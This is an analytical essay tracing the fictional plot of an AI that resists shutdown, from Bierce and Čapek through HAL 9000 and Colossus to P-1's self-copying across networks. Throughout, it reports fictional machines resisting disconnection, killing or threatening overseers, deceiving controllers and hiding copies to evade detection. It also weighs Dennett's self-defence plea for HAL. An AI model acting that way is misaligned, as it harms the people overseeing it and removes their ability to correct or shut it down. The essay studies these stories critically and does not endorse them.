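# Stories of an artificial intelligence that copies itself to survive and strikes back at those who try to switch it off

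## The plot and where it came from

Science fiction often features an artificial intelligence that survives an attempt to switch it off and then retaliates against the people who tried. Novelists and screenwriters have told this story since the 1960s, though most of its elements are older.

The plot usually has four steps. First, people decide to shut the machine down, which can mean cutting its power, deleting it or replacing it with a newer system. The machine finds out and copies all or part of itself to another computer that they can't reach or don't think to check. Then it strikes back, for example by killing the engineer or by seizing weapons and threatening to use them. The ending varies most. The machine may win outright, strike a bargain with the survivors, escape, or seem destroyed until a light blinks on in the last shot. Many stories skip a step or change the order.

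These stories combine self-preservation and retaliation, which are easier to separate than the films suggest. Self-preservation is acting to avoid shutdown or alteration, whatever the motive. Retaliation is harming the attackers, whether to stop them, deter future attackers or get even. A program can preserve itself by escaping and hiding without hurting anyone, and a machine that kills out of spite may be no safer afterwards.

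### Three things that go by the name of copy

The escape is where the stories get muddled, because writers use "copy" for three different things.

- A *stored copy* is a saved version of a program that does nothing until someone or something runs it: a backup in the ordinary sense. It can't notice the engineers coming, and it holds only what the program held at the moment of saving.
- A *running copy* is a second version of the program, active at the same time on another machine. The two start out identical and drift apart as different things happen to them. Destroying one leaves the other going.
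- A *distributed program* is one program whose parts run on many machines, so that losing any one of them does not stop it. It has no twin and no spare. It does need the links between its parts, and if enough of those fail, so does the program.

The attackers face a different task in each case. If the AI has stored a copy, they have to find the file before an accomplice or a timer starts it. If copies are already running, they have to track them down one by one, and they can never be sure they have found the last. If the program is distributed across many computers, they have to cut lines and shut down whole buildings of computers, probably badly disrupting everyone who was using them.

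A program that copies itself to another machine also leaves the original where it was, still running and within reach of the person who came to switch it off. Films often show the old screen going dark as the machine "leaves", but for that to happen the program would have to copy itself and then delete the original, which could be seen as killing itself and leaving a successor. This bears on machine sympathy, a reader's or viewer's concern for the machine as something that can be wronged or killed, because relief that the machine escaped leaves open whether the concern was for the original or the copy.

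### The older parts

The rest of the plot came from writers who worked before computers were networked. Samuel Butler was writing in the age of the steam locomotive. Michigan Public's *'Open the pod bay door, HAL'*, a 2023 history of AI as a film villain, goes back to his article "Darwin Among the Machines" (1863), in which he observed that people had invented machines as helpers and now spent more and more of their time tending, fuelling and repairing them. He worked the idea into a satirical novel, *Erewhon* (1872), whose inhabitants ban machinery before it can develop any further. The shutdown succeeds and no machine objects, because the ban is a precaution against what machines might one day become, including conscious beings, rather than a response to anything they have done.

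The machine that fights back appears in Ambrose Bierce's story "Moxon's Master", which Library of America's *Ambrose Bierce (1842–1914?)* dates to 1899 and calls almost certainly the first to suggest that an artificial intelligence could turn sinister. In Standard Ebooks' *Moxon's Master*, the narrator and an inventor named Moxon spend the first half arguing about whether a machine can think. When thumping starts in the workshop next door, Moxon hurries in. After a scuffle and a curse, he returns with four bleeding scratches on his cheek and explains that he had left a machine running with nothing to work on. The narrator assumes there is a woman in the workshop and jokes that he hopes she will have her gloves on the next time Moxon needs to stop her. The joke makes it easy to miss that Moxon was hurt when he went to deal with a machine that should not have been running.

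Later that night the narrator finds Moxon playing chess against a squat figure in a crimson fez. The figure shrugs irritably, then bangs the table. Moxon calls checkmate and immediately steps behind his chair, as if expecting an attack. A whirring rises inside the automaton, as if its mechanism had escaped the part that regulated it. It shakes, lunges across the table and strangles Moxon. In a flash of light, the narrator sees that its painted face looks calm and thoughtful.

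This is usually called revenge, but the only injury the story shows the automaton suffering is a lost game, and the whirring could point to a mechanical fault. Bierce adds further doubt at the end. The house burns down, and when the narrator asks Moxon's workman Haley whether he rescued the automaton as well, Haley doesn't answer. In the last line the narrator admits that he is less sure than he used to be of what he saw. Library of America (2018) recounts how several scholars in the 1980s and 1990s drew on these doubts to argue that there was never a real automaton, and that the killer was a jealous mistress or Haley himself. The theory didn't catch on, and the science fiction writer Damon Knight replied by blaming the murder on the dentist of Moxon's brother. There was a precedent for a fake automaton, though, in the Turk, a chess-playing machine that toured Europe and America and fooled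 audiences for nearly eighty years with a human chess master inside the cabinet.

Karel Čapek's Czech play of 1920, *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, gave science fiction the word "robot". In the English version (Čapek, 1923), a factory makes robots from artificial living matter and sells them as workers. At first they have no sense of self-preservation. To convince a visitor, Helena, that his typist is a robot, the manager offers to have the typist cut open. The typist doesn't object, and explains that she would "cease to move". Another robot tells the manager that he doesn't fear death. The company treats this indifference as a costly defect, because a robot that feels no pain will put its hand in the machinery and break a finger. The firm's Dr. Gall is therefore developing pain nerves as an automatic protection against damage.

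Ten years later, Gall has secretly gone further in altering the robots because Helena asked him to make them more human. One of the altered robots, Radius, smashes some statues, refuses to work and demands to go to the stamping mill, where the factory destroys faulty robots. He tells Helena that he wants no master and wants to rule over people. When Gall then tests him by describing the mill and how much it will hurt, Radius trembles and his heart flutters. He would rather die than obey, yet he is terrified of dying, and Čapek doesn't try to reconcile the two.

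Helena has him spared. By the next act he is leading the robots who surround the house, and she stops an engineer from shooting him. This is a very harsh judgment of sympathy for machines, but the play ends by encouraging that sympathy. In the epilogue two robots, a young man and a young woman, each offer to be dissected in place of the other, and the last human on earth lets them both go.

The robots' war is a revolt, and only loosely a response to any shutdown. Workmen in America had smashed robots, people had given the robots firearms to use against those workmen, and governments had then turned robots into soldiers. In their manifesto, the robots call man a parasite and order all robots to kill every man and woman, spare the factories and go back to work. The besieged managers disagree about the cause. Gall blames the changes he made to the robots. Busman, the business manager, points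 out that Gall altered only a few hundred, about one in a million, and instead blames how many robots there are, because customers kept ordering them.

*R.U.R.* also comes close to the idea of a backup. The robots can't make more robots without a manuscript by the factory's founder, old Rossum, so the managers plan to sail away with it and dictate terms. When that fails, Busman proposes to trade it for safe passage. But Helena burnt both copies that morning, hoping to end the making of robots. The robots win and start dying out. Eight million wear out in a year, and Radius offers the last man the earth in exchange for a formula he doesn't have. Seton Hill University's *RUR* discusses a version of the play in which the robots' leader is named Damon and had dreamed of building a thousand steam-powered mothers.

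The manuscript is much like a stored copy, since it does nothing until someone runs the factory. But it is a recipe for robots in general, so it could have saved them as a kind without helping Radius himself.

Isaac Asimov made self-preservation a rule for robots but ranked it below two others. His Three Laws of Robotics appeared in full in the 1942 story "Runaround". Under the First Law, a robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. Under the Second, it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. Under the Third, it must protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with either of the others. A robot whose owner orders it to switch off must therefore comply, because obedience outranks survival, and hurting the owner to prevent the order would also break the First Law. The plot can't happen if the Laws hold. Hollywood assumed that they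 don't for the film of *I, Robot*, which, as Michigan Public notes, pits Will Smith against a robot rebellion.

Asimov's Third Law is worded as though a robot could exist in only one place, a gap that nobody in 1942 had much reason to notice. A robot that could save a copy of itself, and had no order against doing so, would seem to be obliged to save one. It could then obey an order to shut down while its copy survived.

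An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues only because it helps reach another goal. A robot that guards its body only so that it can finish its job has self-preservation as an instrumental goal. AI safety researchers have since argued that almost any job would give a robot the same reason to stay switched on. Asimov's robots, however, protect themselves because their makers designed them to, and Radius does so because he is afraid.

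The machine that stops people from switching it off first appears in *Answer* (Brown, 1954), a story of less than a page. An engineer named Dwar Ev throws a switch that joins the computers of ninety-six billion planets into one. His colleague asks the new machine whether there is a God, and it replies that now there is. Dwar Ev leaps for the switch, but lightning from a cloudless sky strikes him down and fuses it shut. The exchange has long been told as a joke. According to Atari Archives' *The computer in science fiction*, the joke probably came from Brown, and at the length of a feature film it becomes *Colossus* or *WarGames*.

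The lightning hits Dwar Ev before he touches the switch, so the machine is preventing a shutdown rather than avenging one. The bolt also fuses the switch, which stops anyone else from trying. This is loss of control, a state in which people can no longer stop or correct a system they built, and it begins within moments of the machine's first word. Michigan Public describes people in the late twentieth century as worried about ceding control to technology, and people in the twenty-first as worried about losing it. That may be true of Hollywood films, but Brown expressed the second worry in a story of a few hundred words in 1954, and Čapek had put it on stage a generation earlier.

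The switch connected the planetary computers, so opening it again would presumably have left ninety-six billion machines running separately. Dwar Ev could have ended only the single mind they formed together. Brown had imagined something close to a distributed program, but he made its survival depend on one switch, and the machine never tries to move elsewhere.

### What nobody had yet thought to copy

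By the mid-1950s, fiction had machines that killed their makers, machines that revolted, machines with orders to protect themselves and a machine that would not let anyone near its switch. It also had machines that multiplied. Butler wrote several chapters on them in *Erewhon*, and a chronology of robot fiction at UC Santa Barbara lists Philip K. Dick's "Autofac" (1955) as a story of machines that can reproduce themselves. But these machines reproduce by making more bodies, which does not help the individual machine that the engineers have come to switch off. To escape, the machine has to be a program, which can leave its body behind.

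Arthur C. Clarke used part of this plot in "Dial F for Frankenstein", which *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction* dates to the January 1964 issue of *Playboy*. Satellites link the world's telephone exchanges, the switches begin to work like the neurons of a brain, and the network comes alive. When it starts to interfere with military systems, the engineers decide to shut down the satellites, but the satellites no longer respond to commands from the ground. Clarke's network has no single switch to fuse, because it runs across all the exchanges at once. However, it hasn't escaped from anywhere, and it has no copy, stored or running, outside the telephone system.

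## HAL 9000 and Colossus, before the network

Four years after his story about a telephone network that comes alive, Clarke wrote about a machine that one man could switch off by hand. HAL 9000 runs the spaceship *Discovery* in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which Clarke developed with the director Stanley Kubrick and which appeared in 1968 as both a film and a novel. HAL has cameras and controls all over the ship, but his mind is housed in one small room. The British novelist D. F. Jones had already written about a computer that people could not switch off. In *Colossus* (1966), which Universal adapted as the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the American government seals a defence computer inside the Rocky Mountains and gives it control of the country's nuclear missiles.

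Neither machine tries to copy itself. HAL kills the people who could reach him, and Colossus makes everyone afraid to try.

### HAL overhears

*Discovery* carries five astronauts, three of them in hibernation. In the film, HAL tells the two who are awake, Dave Bowman and Frank Poole, that a part in the ship's antenna is about to fail. He seems to be wrong, and an identical computer at Mission Control disagrees with him. Bowman and Poole shut themselves in a pod, a small craft for working outside the ship, and give HAL an order to check whether he can hear them. When he doesn't respond, they talk about disconnecting him, though Bowman admits he doesn't know what HAL would think about that. HAL reads their lips through the pod's window.

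When Poole goes out to put the part back, HAL uses a pod to kill him. Bowman takes another pod to fetch the body and leaves his helmet behind. While he is away, HAL turns off life support for the three hibernating crew members, then refuses to let Bowman back in. Bowman blows the pod's hatch, crosses a short stretch of vacuum into the emergency airlock and heads for HAL's memory room.

HAL refuses to open the pod bay doors, telling Bowman that the mission is too important for him to jeopardise. HAL also says he knows that Bowman and Poole were planning to disconnect him, which he can't allow. These could be the same reason if HAL thinks the mission will fail without him, because staying switched on would then be an instrumental goal. But a machine that was simply afraid might say the same thing.

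The film doesn't settle why HAL acts as he does. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry on *2001*, Kubrick held back Clarke's novel, so for the first three months audiences had only the film. In an interview with Joseph Gelmis in *The Film Director as Superstar*, Kubrick said that HAL had an "acute emotional crisis" because he could not accept evidence that he was fallible, and compared it to a nervous breakdown. If so, the talk in the pod hurts HAL both by threatening to end him and by confirming that his colleagues think he made a mistake.

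### What Clarke's novel adds

Clarke instead traces HAL's breakdown to his orders to hide the mission's real purpose from Bowman and Poole, which the planners have told to HAL and the three sleepers. HAL was built to be accurate, and what Clarke calls the conflict "between truth, and concealment of truth" wears him down until he starts making errors that he can't admit to himself. In LitCharts' study guide to *2001*, HAL reports a second antenna fault, pauses for an oddly long time when Bowman questions him, and then reminds Bowman that he is incapable of error. The chief programmer on Earth traces the problem to HAL's prediction circuits. When superiors on Earth start to order HAL's disconnection, he fakes an antenna failure to cut them off.

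In Clarke's novel, HAL breaks the antenna link to stop an order from coming in. This is telling to readers who know later fiction, because an AI that wanted to escape would need the antenna, its only way off the ship. It doesn't seem to occur to HAL, or to Clarke, that any part of HAL could be sent out.

The sleepers also die differently in the book. After Poole's death, Bowman wants to wake them and asks for manual control of the hibernation system, but HAL refuses. According to the study guide SparkNotes, HAL gives in when Bowman threatens to disconnect him, and as the sleepers begin to stir, Bowman hears the airlock doors opening. HAL is emptying the ship of air. Bowman barely reaches an emergency shelter, and the three sleepers die.

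Both study guides take Clarke to mean that HAL could have coped with keeping the secret if nobody had threatened to disconnect him. According to LitCharts, HAL sees disconnection as death, and Clarke calls it "an unimaginable state of unconsciousness". The plan to disconnect HAL as a precaution therefore causes the disaster. Clarke also writes that HAL acts "without rancor", which makes this a clear case of self-preservation without revenge.

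The essayist John Menick calls Clarke's explanation ill-advised because it amounts to a computer breaking when it has to lie. The objection has some force, since lying is a strange weakness in a machine that can fake an antenna failure. Clarke went further in the sequel, *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982), where HAL's designer, Dr Chandra, works out that HAL killed the crew so that he would have nobody left to deceive. HAL's fear of disconnection hardly matters in that version. But three of the four people he killed were the sleepers, who already knew the secret. The 1968 novel explains their deaths better, because in it HAL is afraid of being disconnected.

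### Could HAL plead self-defence?

In *When Hal Kills, Who's to Blame?* (1997), the philosopher Daniel Dennett considered whether HAL was guilty of murder. The MIT Press republished the essay as *Did HAL Commit Murder?* in 2020.

Murder requires *mens rea*, a guilty mind. Dennett says this takes purposes and beliefs, but not guilt or any other feeling. He thinks some real computers already had thin versions of these purposes and beliefs. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a game in 1996, it found winning moves that its programmers could not have found. But Deep Blue could not even cheat at chess, let alone commit a crime. It also had no beliefs about its own beliefs or desires about its own desires, which Dennett considers necessary for moral responsibility. HAL seems to have both. He remarks that he has never seen anything quite like this, and he complains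 of a suspicion he can't get rid of. HAL can therefore stand trial, and the remaining question is whether he has an excuse.

Dennett considers three possible excuses for HAL's killings. HAL may have been insane, if he has states enough like emotions to break down as emotions do. He may have been brainwashed, since Clarke describes him as trained for his mission, and training can go so far that it leaves someone unable to respond to reasons. Or he may have acted under duress, which Dennett treats as the reverse of the other two, because a person who kills in self-defence is perfectly rational and has an overwhelming reason to do something terrible.

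Dennett then speaks as HAL's lawyer. Bowman's decision to disable HAL was serious, but it was assault and not attempted murder, because Bowman removed the memory units without smashing them and so put HAL into an indefinite coma. In the terms used earlier, HAL became a stored copy of himself, and in *2010* Chandra restarts him. But HAL might not have known that he could come back. Dennett argues that if HAL's trainers never told him, his ignorance might be excusable, and the prospect of what Clarke calls unimaginable unconsciousness might be enough to justify self-defence.

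I. e., HAL's fear may have been reasonable even if it was mistaken.

 That still leaves the question of what the fear entitled him to do.

The plea is weak for Poole. He was replacing an antenna part when HAL killed him, which was no threat to HAL, and HAL hadn't tried anything milder, such as telling the two men that he had overheard them or asking what would happen to him. The plea fails altogether for the sleepers, at least in the film, because they had threatened nobody. HAL killed them by turning off their life support, so he isn't covered by Dennett's argument that someone who lets another person die out of fear for his own life is not a murderer. The plea is a little stronger in the novel, where Bowman has just threatened to disconnect HAL and is waking three people who could help him do it.

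Dennett also argues that if HAL believed the mission would fail without him, he faced the same dilemma as a person who has devoted his life to something he values above everything else. Dennett asks what he himself would do in that position and doesn't answer. The argument is moving, but it has little to do with self-defence, and it would excuse anyone who killed his colleagues for the sake of the work. It also relies on HAL's judgement when that judgement was failing. Diminished responsibility looks like the better plea, and it fits Kubrick's talk of a breakdown.

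### Why viewers pity him anyway

HAL has killed four people by the time Bowman disconnects him, yet many viewers find the disconnection the saddest scene in the film. Sympathy for HAL starts earlier, in the pod scene. The Los Angeles Review of Books' *Hal’s Ready for His Close-up* treats the shot of HAL's lens there as a close-up of a character in crisis, who has just realised that his crewmates are about to betray him.

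Much of HAL's effect comes from his voice. Kubrick told Gelmis that he replaced the first actor, Martin Balsam, because he sounded too colloquially American, and chose the Canadian Douglas Rain for his bland mid-Atlantic accent. HAL never shouts. As Bowman climbs towards the memory room, HAL asks what he thinks he is doing and suggests that he take a stress pill and think things over. Bowman doesn't reply, and for a long time the only human sound is his breathing inside the helmet.

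HAL does the talking, while the man shutting him down acts mechanically. The essay *2001*, in a University of Southern California collection on computers in film, describes the two as trading places and notes that the scene mirrors the killing of the sleeping crew members. HAL watched them die in silence while the life-support alarms beeped. The audience knows almost nothing about the sleepers because they never woke up, but HAL has been good company for much of the voyage and gets to plead for his life.

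HAL tries to talk Bowman out of disconnecting him. He admits to some poor decisions, promises to do better, and declares that he still has the greatest enthusiasm for the mission, a line that Dennett places somewhere between sincerity and a desperate ploy. Then he says that he is afraid. Earlier in the film, Bowman told an interviewer that HAL acts as if he had emotions because his makers programmed him that way, and that nobody could truthfully say whether the feelings were real. The audience therefore watches the scene without knowing whether HAL's fear is real. People in later experiments face the same uncertainty when they have to switch off a pleading robot.

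HAL also dies slowly. He has no single off switch, so Bowman turns a key in one module after another, and each turn removes part of HAL's mind. HAL says he can feel it going. He falls back to his earliest memories, gives the date he became operational, and offers to sing a song his instructor taught him. Bowman says he would like to hear it, which The Independent's *Story of the Scene* describes as a moment of compassion. HAL sings "Daisy Bell" as his voice deepens and slows. Clarke had heard an IBM computer sing the same song at a demonstration in the early 1960s, so the scene recalls the early days of computers as well as HAL's own.

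HAL's deactivation would be much less sad if there were another HAL to carry on. Dennett remarks that once somebody had built one HAL, the computer industry could turn out thousands, as easily as it copies compact discs. Kubrick's film has a twin at Mission Control, but it never speaks to HAL or saves him. Archives Hub's *Stanley Kubrick* reproduces a draft script that puts a second HAL in the deactivation scene. While the first pleads, the second tells Bowman to take no notice, because HAL has become dangerously unreliable and must be disconnected. Kubrick dropped this second voice. It would have reassured the audience that Bowman was right, and it would have made HAL look replaceable just when he needed to seem unique.

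### Colossus answers each attack

Unlike HAL, Colossus has no memory room that someone with a key could enter. It has its own nuclear reactor, and a radioactive moat keeps people out. Pynadath (2007), in *Evil AI @ The Movies*, a humorous essay by an AI researcher, attributes the difference to who funded the two machines. HAL came from a space programme that gave its astronauts a way to shut off his higher functions. The military, worried about Soviet saboteurs, deliberately built Colossus without one, and its defences keep Americans out too.

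In the film, Dr Charles Forbin switches on Colossus, the computer he designed. Almost at once it warns that there is another system, and the Soviets announce their own defence computer, Guardian. The machines ask to be linked, and both governments agree, hoping to learn about the other side. Colossus and Guardian begin with simple multiplication, move quickly through calculus and then develop a language that no human can read. The University of Southern California essay on the film, *Colossus*, notes that it was released a few months after engineers made the first connection on ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet.

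The two leaders fear that Colossus and Guardian are trading secrets, so their first attack is to cut the link between them. On a wall map in Washington, lines light up and go dark as Colossus looks for another route to Guardian. Sci-fi Interfaces' *Routing Board* (2019) objects that this makes no sense, because anyone who wanted to isolate Colossus would cut the few lines that lead out of it, leaving it no network to search. Still, this search for a way to send a message is the closest that Colossus comes to spreading.

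When the search for a route fails, both machines demand the link back. The leaders refuse, and each machine fires a missile at the other's country. Young recounts that the machines won't shoot the missiles down until they can communicate again, so the governments reconnect them. Colossus stops the missile heading for Texas, but it is too late to stop the other, which destroys a Soviet oil field and a nearby town. In Jones's novel, the machines intercept both missiles, but the explosions still kill thousands of people.

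Forbin then travels to Rome for a secret meeting with Guardian's designer, Dr Kuprin. When the machines find out, they order Forbin home and threaten to destroy Moscow unless the Soviet government kills Kuprin. Soviet agents shoot Kuprin. Back in America, Colossus has cameras installed to watch Forbin day and night.

To get some privacy, Forbin pretends that his colleague Cleo Markham is his mistress. He and Colossus negotiate how many nights a week he needs her, and when he says every night, Colossus points out that it asked what he requires and not what he wants. It does agree to leave them alone in bed, where they pass on messages and plan. (They also fall in love, which was not part of the plan.)

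One of the programmers suggests trying to overload Colossus with an attack hidden in an ordinary test program. This is the only direct attempt to disable the computer itself, and it fails. Colossus has the programmers responsible executed outside their workplace and orders their bodies left there for twenty-four hours.

The other plan is cleverer because it leaves the computer alone. Forbin has realised that Colossus is only as strong as its missiles, so the two governments begin replacing the detonators with fakes, which they expect to take three years. Then Colossus orders them to aim the missiles at countries outside its control. This gives them an excuse to work on the missiles much sooner, and they celebrate. But Colossus has been watching, and during a broadcast to the whole world it reveals that it knows about the sabotage. It detonates two missiles on American and Soviet soil, killing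 thousands, so that people will "learn by experience that I do not tolerate interference". In the novel, it sets off a tampered warhead in its silo and then fires a Soviet missile at Los Angeles.

### Survival by deterrence

Colossus survives all this without moving or saving a copy. It relies on deterrence, threatening attackers with more harm than they are willing to accept. Pynadath reduces its strategy to nuking anyone who refuses a demand, and jokes that a machine with nuclear weapons hardly needs to be intelligent.

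He is right about the weapons, but Colossus can't rule with them unless people believe its threat, and the ruined oil field convinces them. Colossus also has to know when they are cheating, because Forbin's plan to leave it with dud warheads would have worked if it had stayed secret. The cameras therefore protect Colossus at least as much as the mountain does. It can launch a missile by itself, but it can't shoot Kuprin or install a camera, so it also needs people who are too frightened to refuse its orders.

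HAL kills people to stop them from disconnecting him, whereas Colossus kills as a warning to everyone else. The programmers it executes have already failed, and most of the people who die in the explosions had nothing to do with the sabotage. Colossus shows no sign of enjoying the killing or bearing a grudge. Skynet, the defence computer of the *Terminator* films, also responds to an attempted shutdown with nuclear missiles, but it doesn't offer the survivors terms.

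Colossus's link to Guardian, the Soviet machine, might look like a safeguard. *Colossus* has the American machine destroying the Soviet one, but in the film Colossus announces that the two have fused, and Sci-fi Interfaces calls the combined machine Unity. If the two are one mind, it may be a distributed program running in both countries, and one half might survive the loss of the other. The story never shows whether it would, because the only attack on the computer itself, a rigged test program, fails. Colossus also has enough power to get new hardware built, so it doesn't have to move onto other machines in secret. It orders people to clear the island of Crete (the Isle of Wight in the novel) to make room for a larger computer.

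Colossus never says that it is afraid of dying. Its purpose was to prevent war, and it argues that it has done so. Self-preservation is an instrumental goal for it, because the governments would regain control of the missiles if someone switched it off. In its broadcast, as quoted in All The Tropes' *Colossus*, it offers the world either "the peace of plenty and content", which requires obedience, or the peace of the dead. It adds that being ruled by a machine is not as bad as being ruled by other people. Forbin would like to dismiss this argument, but that is harder to do after two governments have lied to their citizens about a destroyed town.

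The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Colossus, the Forbin Project* contrasts the neurotic HAL with an emotionless and arrogant Colossus. Their characters certainly affect how much sympathy they get, but so does whether they have been defeated. Bowman can be kind to HAL because he has already won, and the audience can pity HAL because he is dying and can't hurt anyone else. Colossus gives nobody that chance, and in Jones's sequels it takes Martians to immobilise it.

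Colossus wants its subjects to love it. It tells Forbin that people will come to regard it with respect and awe, and in time with love, because they will defend whatever serves their own interest. In the film, Forbin answers "Never!", and Jones's novel ends with the same word as a question, "Never?"

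## P-1, the program that spreads in order to live

Unlike HAL and Colossus, which stay where their makers put them, the program in Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977) runs on other people's computers and moves between them over telephone lines. It survives an attempt by the student who wrote it to destroy it. Years later it kills a government investigator, fights off soldiers, seems to be destroyed in an explosion and then sends a message. The novel is the earliest known story to contain every step of the plot this report covers, although several others came close.

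### A student takes over the system

In 1974 Gregory Burgess is drifting through arts courses at the University of Waterloo in Canada when friends show him the university's mainframe, a large IBM computer that many people share. He becomes obsessed with taking it over. The mainframe has a supervisor, a program that controls what all the others may do. Donald Byrd, who worked in academic computing at Indiana University, explained in the magazine Byte (1981) that Gregory has to set one value to zero so that the hardware treats his program as the supervisor.

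The university expels him, and he carries on with rented time on a commercial computer. He takes his method from a *Scientific American* article about a system of matchboxes that the computer scientist Donald Michie devised to learn tic-tac-toe. Each box stands for a possible move and holds beads of two colours, one for yes and one for no. The player shakes the box and draws a bead. If the boxes lose, the player removes a bead of the drawn colour from each box used, and if they win, the player adds one. Bad moves gradually disappear, and in theory the boxes stop losing.

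Gregory applies this to breaking into computers. His program, which he calls The System, looks for a telephone link to another machine and tries to take over that machine's supervisor. It records what failed so it can do better next time. Once inside, it installs a copy of itself along with everything it has learned. It can also work out what a piece of machine code does and write new code for a task, so it can improve itself. Byrd calculates that the program's spare subroutines, which fill nearly four reels of tape, would come to about 800,000 lines, a lot for one undergraduate to have written.

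Gregory releases The System on 14 September 1974. It spreads to 114 computers in two days according to Byrd, or in one according to Kirkus Reviews (1977). Gregory becomes frightened and sends out a routine to destroy it. The routine fails, but The System stops answering him, so he assumes it has worked. The program, later known as P-1, survives this first attempt to shut it down by keeping quiet, without hurting anyone.

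### From two goals to hunger and fear

Gregory gave the program two goals, to take as much storage from each computer as it could without disturbing the host's work and to avoid detection. According to a passage quoted in Byte, it would if necessary "delete itself entirely in the interest of the host's operation". Gregory therefore ranked the program's survival below the host's work, much as Asimov ranked a robot's survival below its other duties. P-1 overrides its programming within 48 hours, according to Byrd.

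When P-1 finds Gregory again, it explains how it came to life. It says that its search for storage and its avoidance of detection were enough like hunger and fear that a mind began to grow once it had enough memory.

Self-preservation follows from each of Gregory's two goals. A deleted program can't collect more storage, and an operator who detects P-1 will delete it. P-1 would therefore have an instrumental reason to stay alive even if it felt nothing. Ryan also asks the reader to accept that a goal that works like fear becomes fear when the program is big enough, but the only support he gives is P-1's own word.

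The matchboxes learn by losing, but a deleted program can't learn from its loss unless copies of it survive. P-1 has other copies, so if an operator catches one, the rest can record what it did wrong and avoid repeating it. Because P-1 can be deleted many times, it can learn from experience to fear deletion, which a program confined to one computer could hardly do.

### Twenty thousand mainframes

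P-1 keeps growing through 1975 and 1976. It starts a history file so it can base decisions on past ones, spreads to 7,700 computers and learns how telephone exchanges work. It also learns that the main threats to it are power failures and people.

By now Gregory is a programmer at an American computing firm. The PorPor Books Blog's *Book Review* (2011) recounts that the firm's mainframe suspends its work and prints CALL GREGORY. He thinks someone is typing remotely. When he realises it is P-1, he enters an old command that makes the program report its size. P-1 has spread to about 20,000 mainframes, almost every computer in the United States, with a combined 5,800 megabytes of memory.

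That comes to an average of 0.29 megabytes each, or room for about 290,000 characters, which is probably too little to hold the text of the novel itself (373 pages in paperback). P-1 can't use all of this memory, since the hosts need some of it for their own work. At first it could leave a complete running copy on every machine, but by now no ordinary mainframe can hold the whole program. P-1 must have become a distributed program, as Skynet does in a later *Terminator* film.

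P-1 has also nearly run out of computers to take over, which is why it needs Gregory. A scientist named Hundley has been working on Crysto, an experimental memory much faster than anything in use. P-1 supplies grant money so that Gregory can hire him and build a four-gigabyte unit. The unit would have as much memory as about 14,000 of P-1's mainframes combined, enough to hold all of P-1.

P-1 wants to live at Pi-Delta, a secret military computer centre in West Virginia that can run for long periods without outside help. Its attempt to break in has already put investigators on its trail. Pi-Delta appeals to P-1 because it fears power cuts and people. But the move would take it from thousands of places, which nobody could attack at once, to a single building that the army could surround.

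Readers today are likely to object that a mind wouldn't fit in 5,800 megabytes. Byrd's chief complaint in Byte was about P-1's knowledge. When P-1 escapes, it knows no English and nothing about the world, and its only teacher is a student who, Ryan himself says, is no genius, yet it returns speaking like a native. In one scene it shows off by turning a computer off and on again, and remarks that the hard part is powering it back up. Byrd pointed out that nobody in 1981 was close to writing a program that understood English as well as a child of eight or nine. He also suggested that Ryan could have made the story more plausible by setting it in the 1990s, on imaginary IBM machines.

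Byrd was right about 1981, but his objection to a self-taught program now holds up less well than the objection about memory. Language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text, have since become fluent without anyone teaching them grammar, though they needed far more text than P-1's mainframes could have held.

Byrd preferred James P. Hogan's *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* (1979), for which Hogan consulted Marvin Minsky, director of MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. In the novel, researchers worry that a more intelligent worldwide computer network might develop a drive to preserve itself and treat people as a threat. To find out, they build a separate computer called Spartacus on a space station, give it a survival instinct and attack it. They begin by switching off one of its processors. As a last resort they can destroy its power source, but Spartacus ensures that doing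 so would kill them too. The fighting stops only when people and machine have to cooperate to save the station.

Gregory gave P-1 its goals without suspecting that they might amount to an instinct for survival, whereas Hogan's researchers at least chose to run the risk, and did so away from Earth.

### Defence or revenge?

Burke, a navy investigator looking into the break-in at Pi-Delta, works out that the intruder is a program and traces it to Gregory. Under threat of arrest, Gregory and Hundley go to Pi-Delta and persuade P-1 to work as the centre's security monitor. P-1 seems to have everything it wanted, including people with a reason to protect it.

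P-1 keeps a personality profile of everyone it deals with, and it concludes from Burke's profile that he will eventually be dangerous. It changes what an air traffic controller sees on his screen. The controller gives the wrong instructions, and Burke's plane crashes.

P-1 kills Burke because of a forecast about his character. The killing isn't revenge, since P-1 has no injury to avenge, and it is a poor case of self-defence too. HAL had at least overheard two men discussing whether to disconnect him. Killing Burke removed a threat if the forecast was right, but it also gave the military a strong reason to fear a program that could bring down aircraft.

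The military decides that P-1 is unstable and attacks the building. P-1 first tries to save itself without retaliating, by transmitting itself over Pi-Delta's microwave links. If this had worked, nobody would have had to be hurt, but the attackers notice and destroy the antennas.

When soldiers assault the underground complex, P-1 sets off explosives already placed around the building to defend against such an attack. This is the book's strongest case for self-defence, because the soldiers have come to destroy P-1 and have blocked its attempt to leave. A reader who thinks P-1 is only a program will still say it had no right to kill to save itself, and Ryan doesn't settle that question.

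P-1 then agrees to let the soldiers in to avoid further deaths, something neither HAL nor Colossus would do. Gregory had written a program that would delete itself if it was harming its host. P-1 dropped that rule in its first two days, but now follows something like it for the sake of people.

The soldiers enter the computer room and start laying charges. Gregory tries to stop them, and they kill him. P-1 detonates the remaining explosives and destroys the building and everyone in it.

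The explosion looks like revenge for Gregory's death. P-1 had already agreed to stop fighting, blowing up its own computers could not save them, and nothing else had changed. P-1 may instead have been trying to hide its survival. Byrd describes it as playing possum, and a program that wants people to think it is dead benefits from leaving no witnesses. If P-1 knew that part of it was safe elsewhere, its surrender was also less of a sacrifice than it seemed. But a program that cared only about hiding would have had little reason to surrender, so grief explains the explosion better.

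Months later Gregory's widow, Linda, visits the computer lab at Waterloo and sadly types "p 1" on a terminal. As she turns to go, the terminal clatters and prints OOLCAY ITAY, Pig Latin for "cool it". P-1 is alive and seems to be asking her not to draw attention to it. Avoiding detection was one of its first two goals.

It's less clear which version of P-1 has answered. Part of the program may have got out before the antennas fell, or it may have left enough of itself on the old mainframes to carry on. Either way, the survivor could have no memory of its last hours at Pi-Delta, so it might not remember agreeing to die or know how Gregory died.

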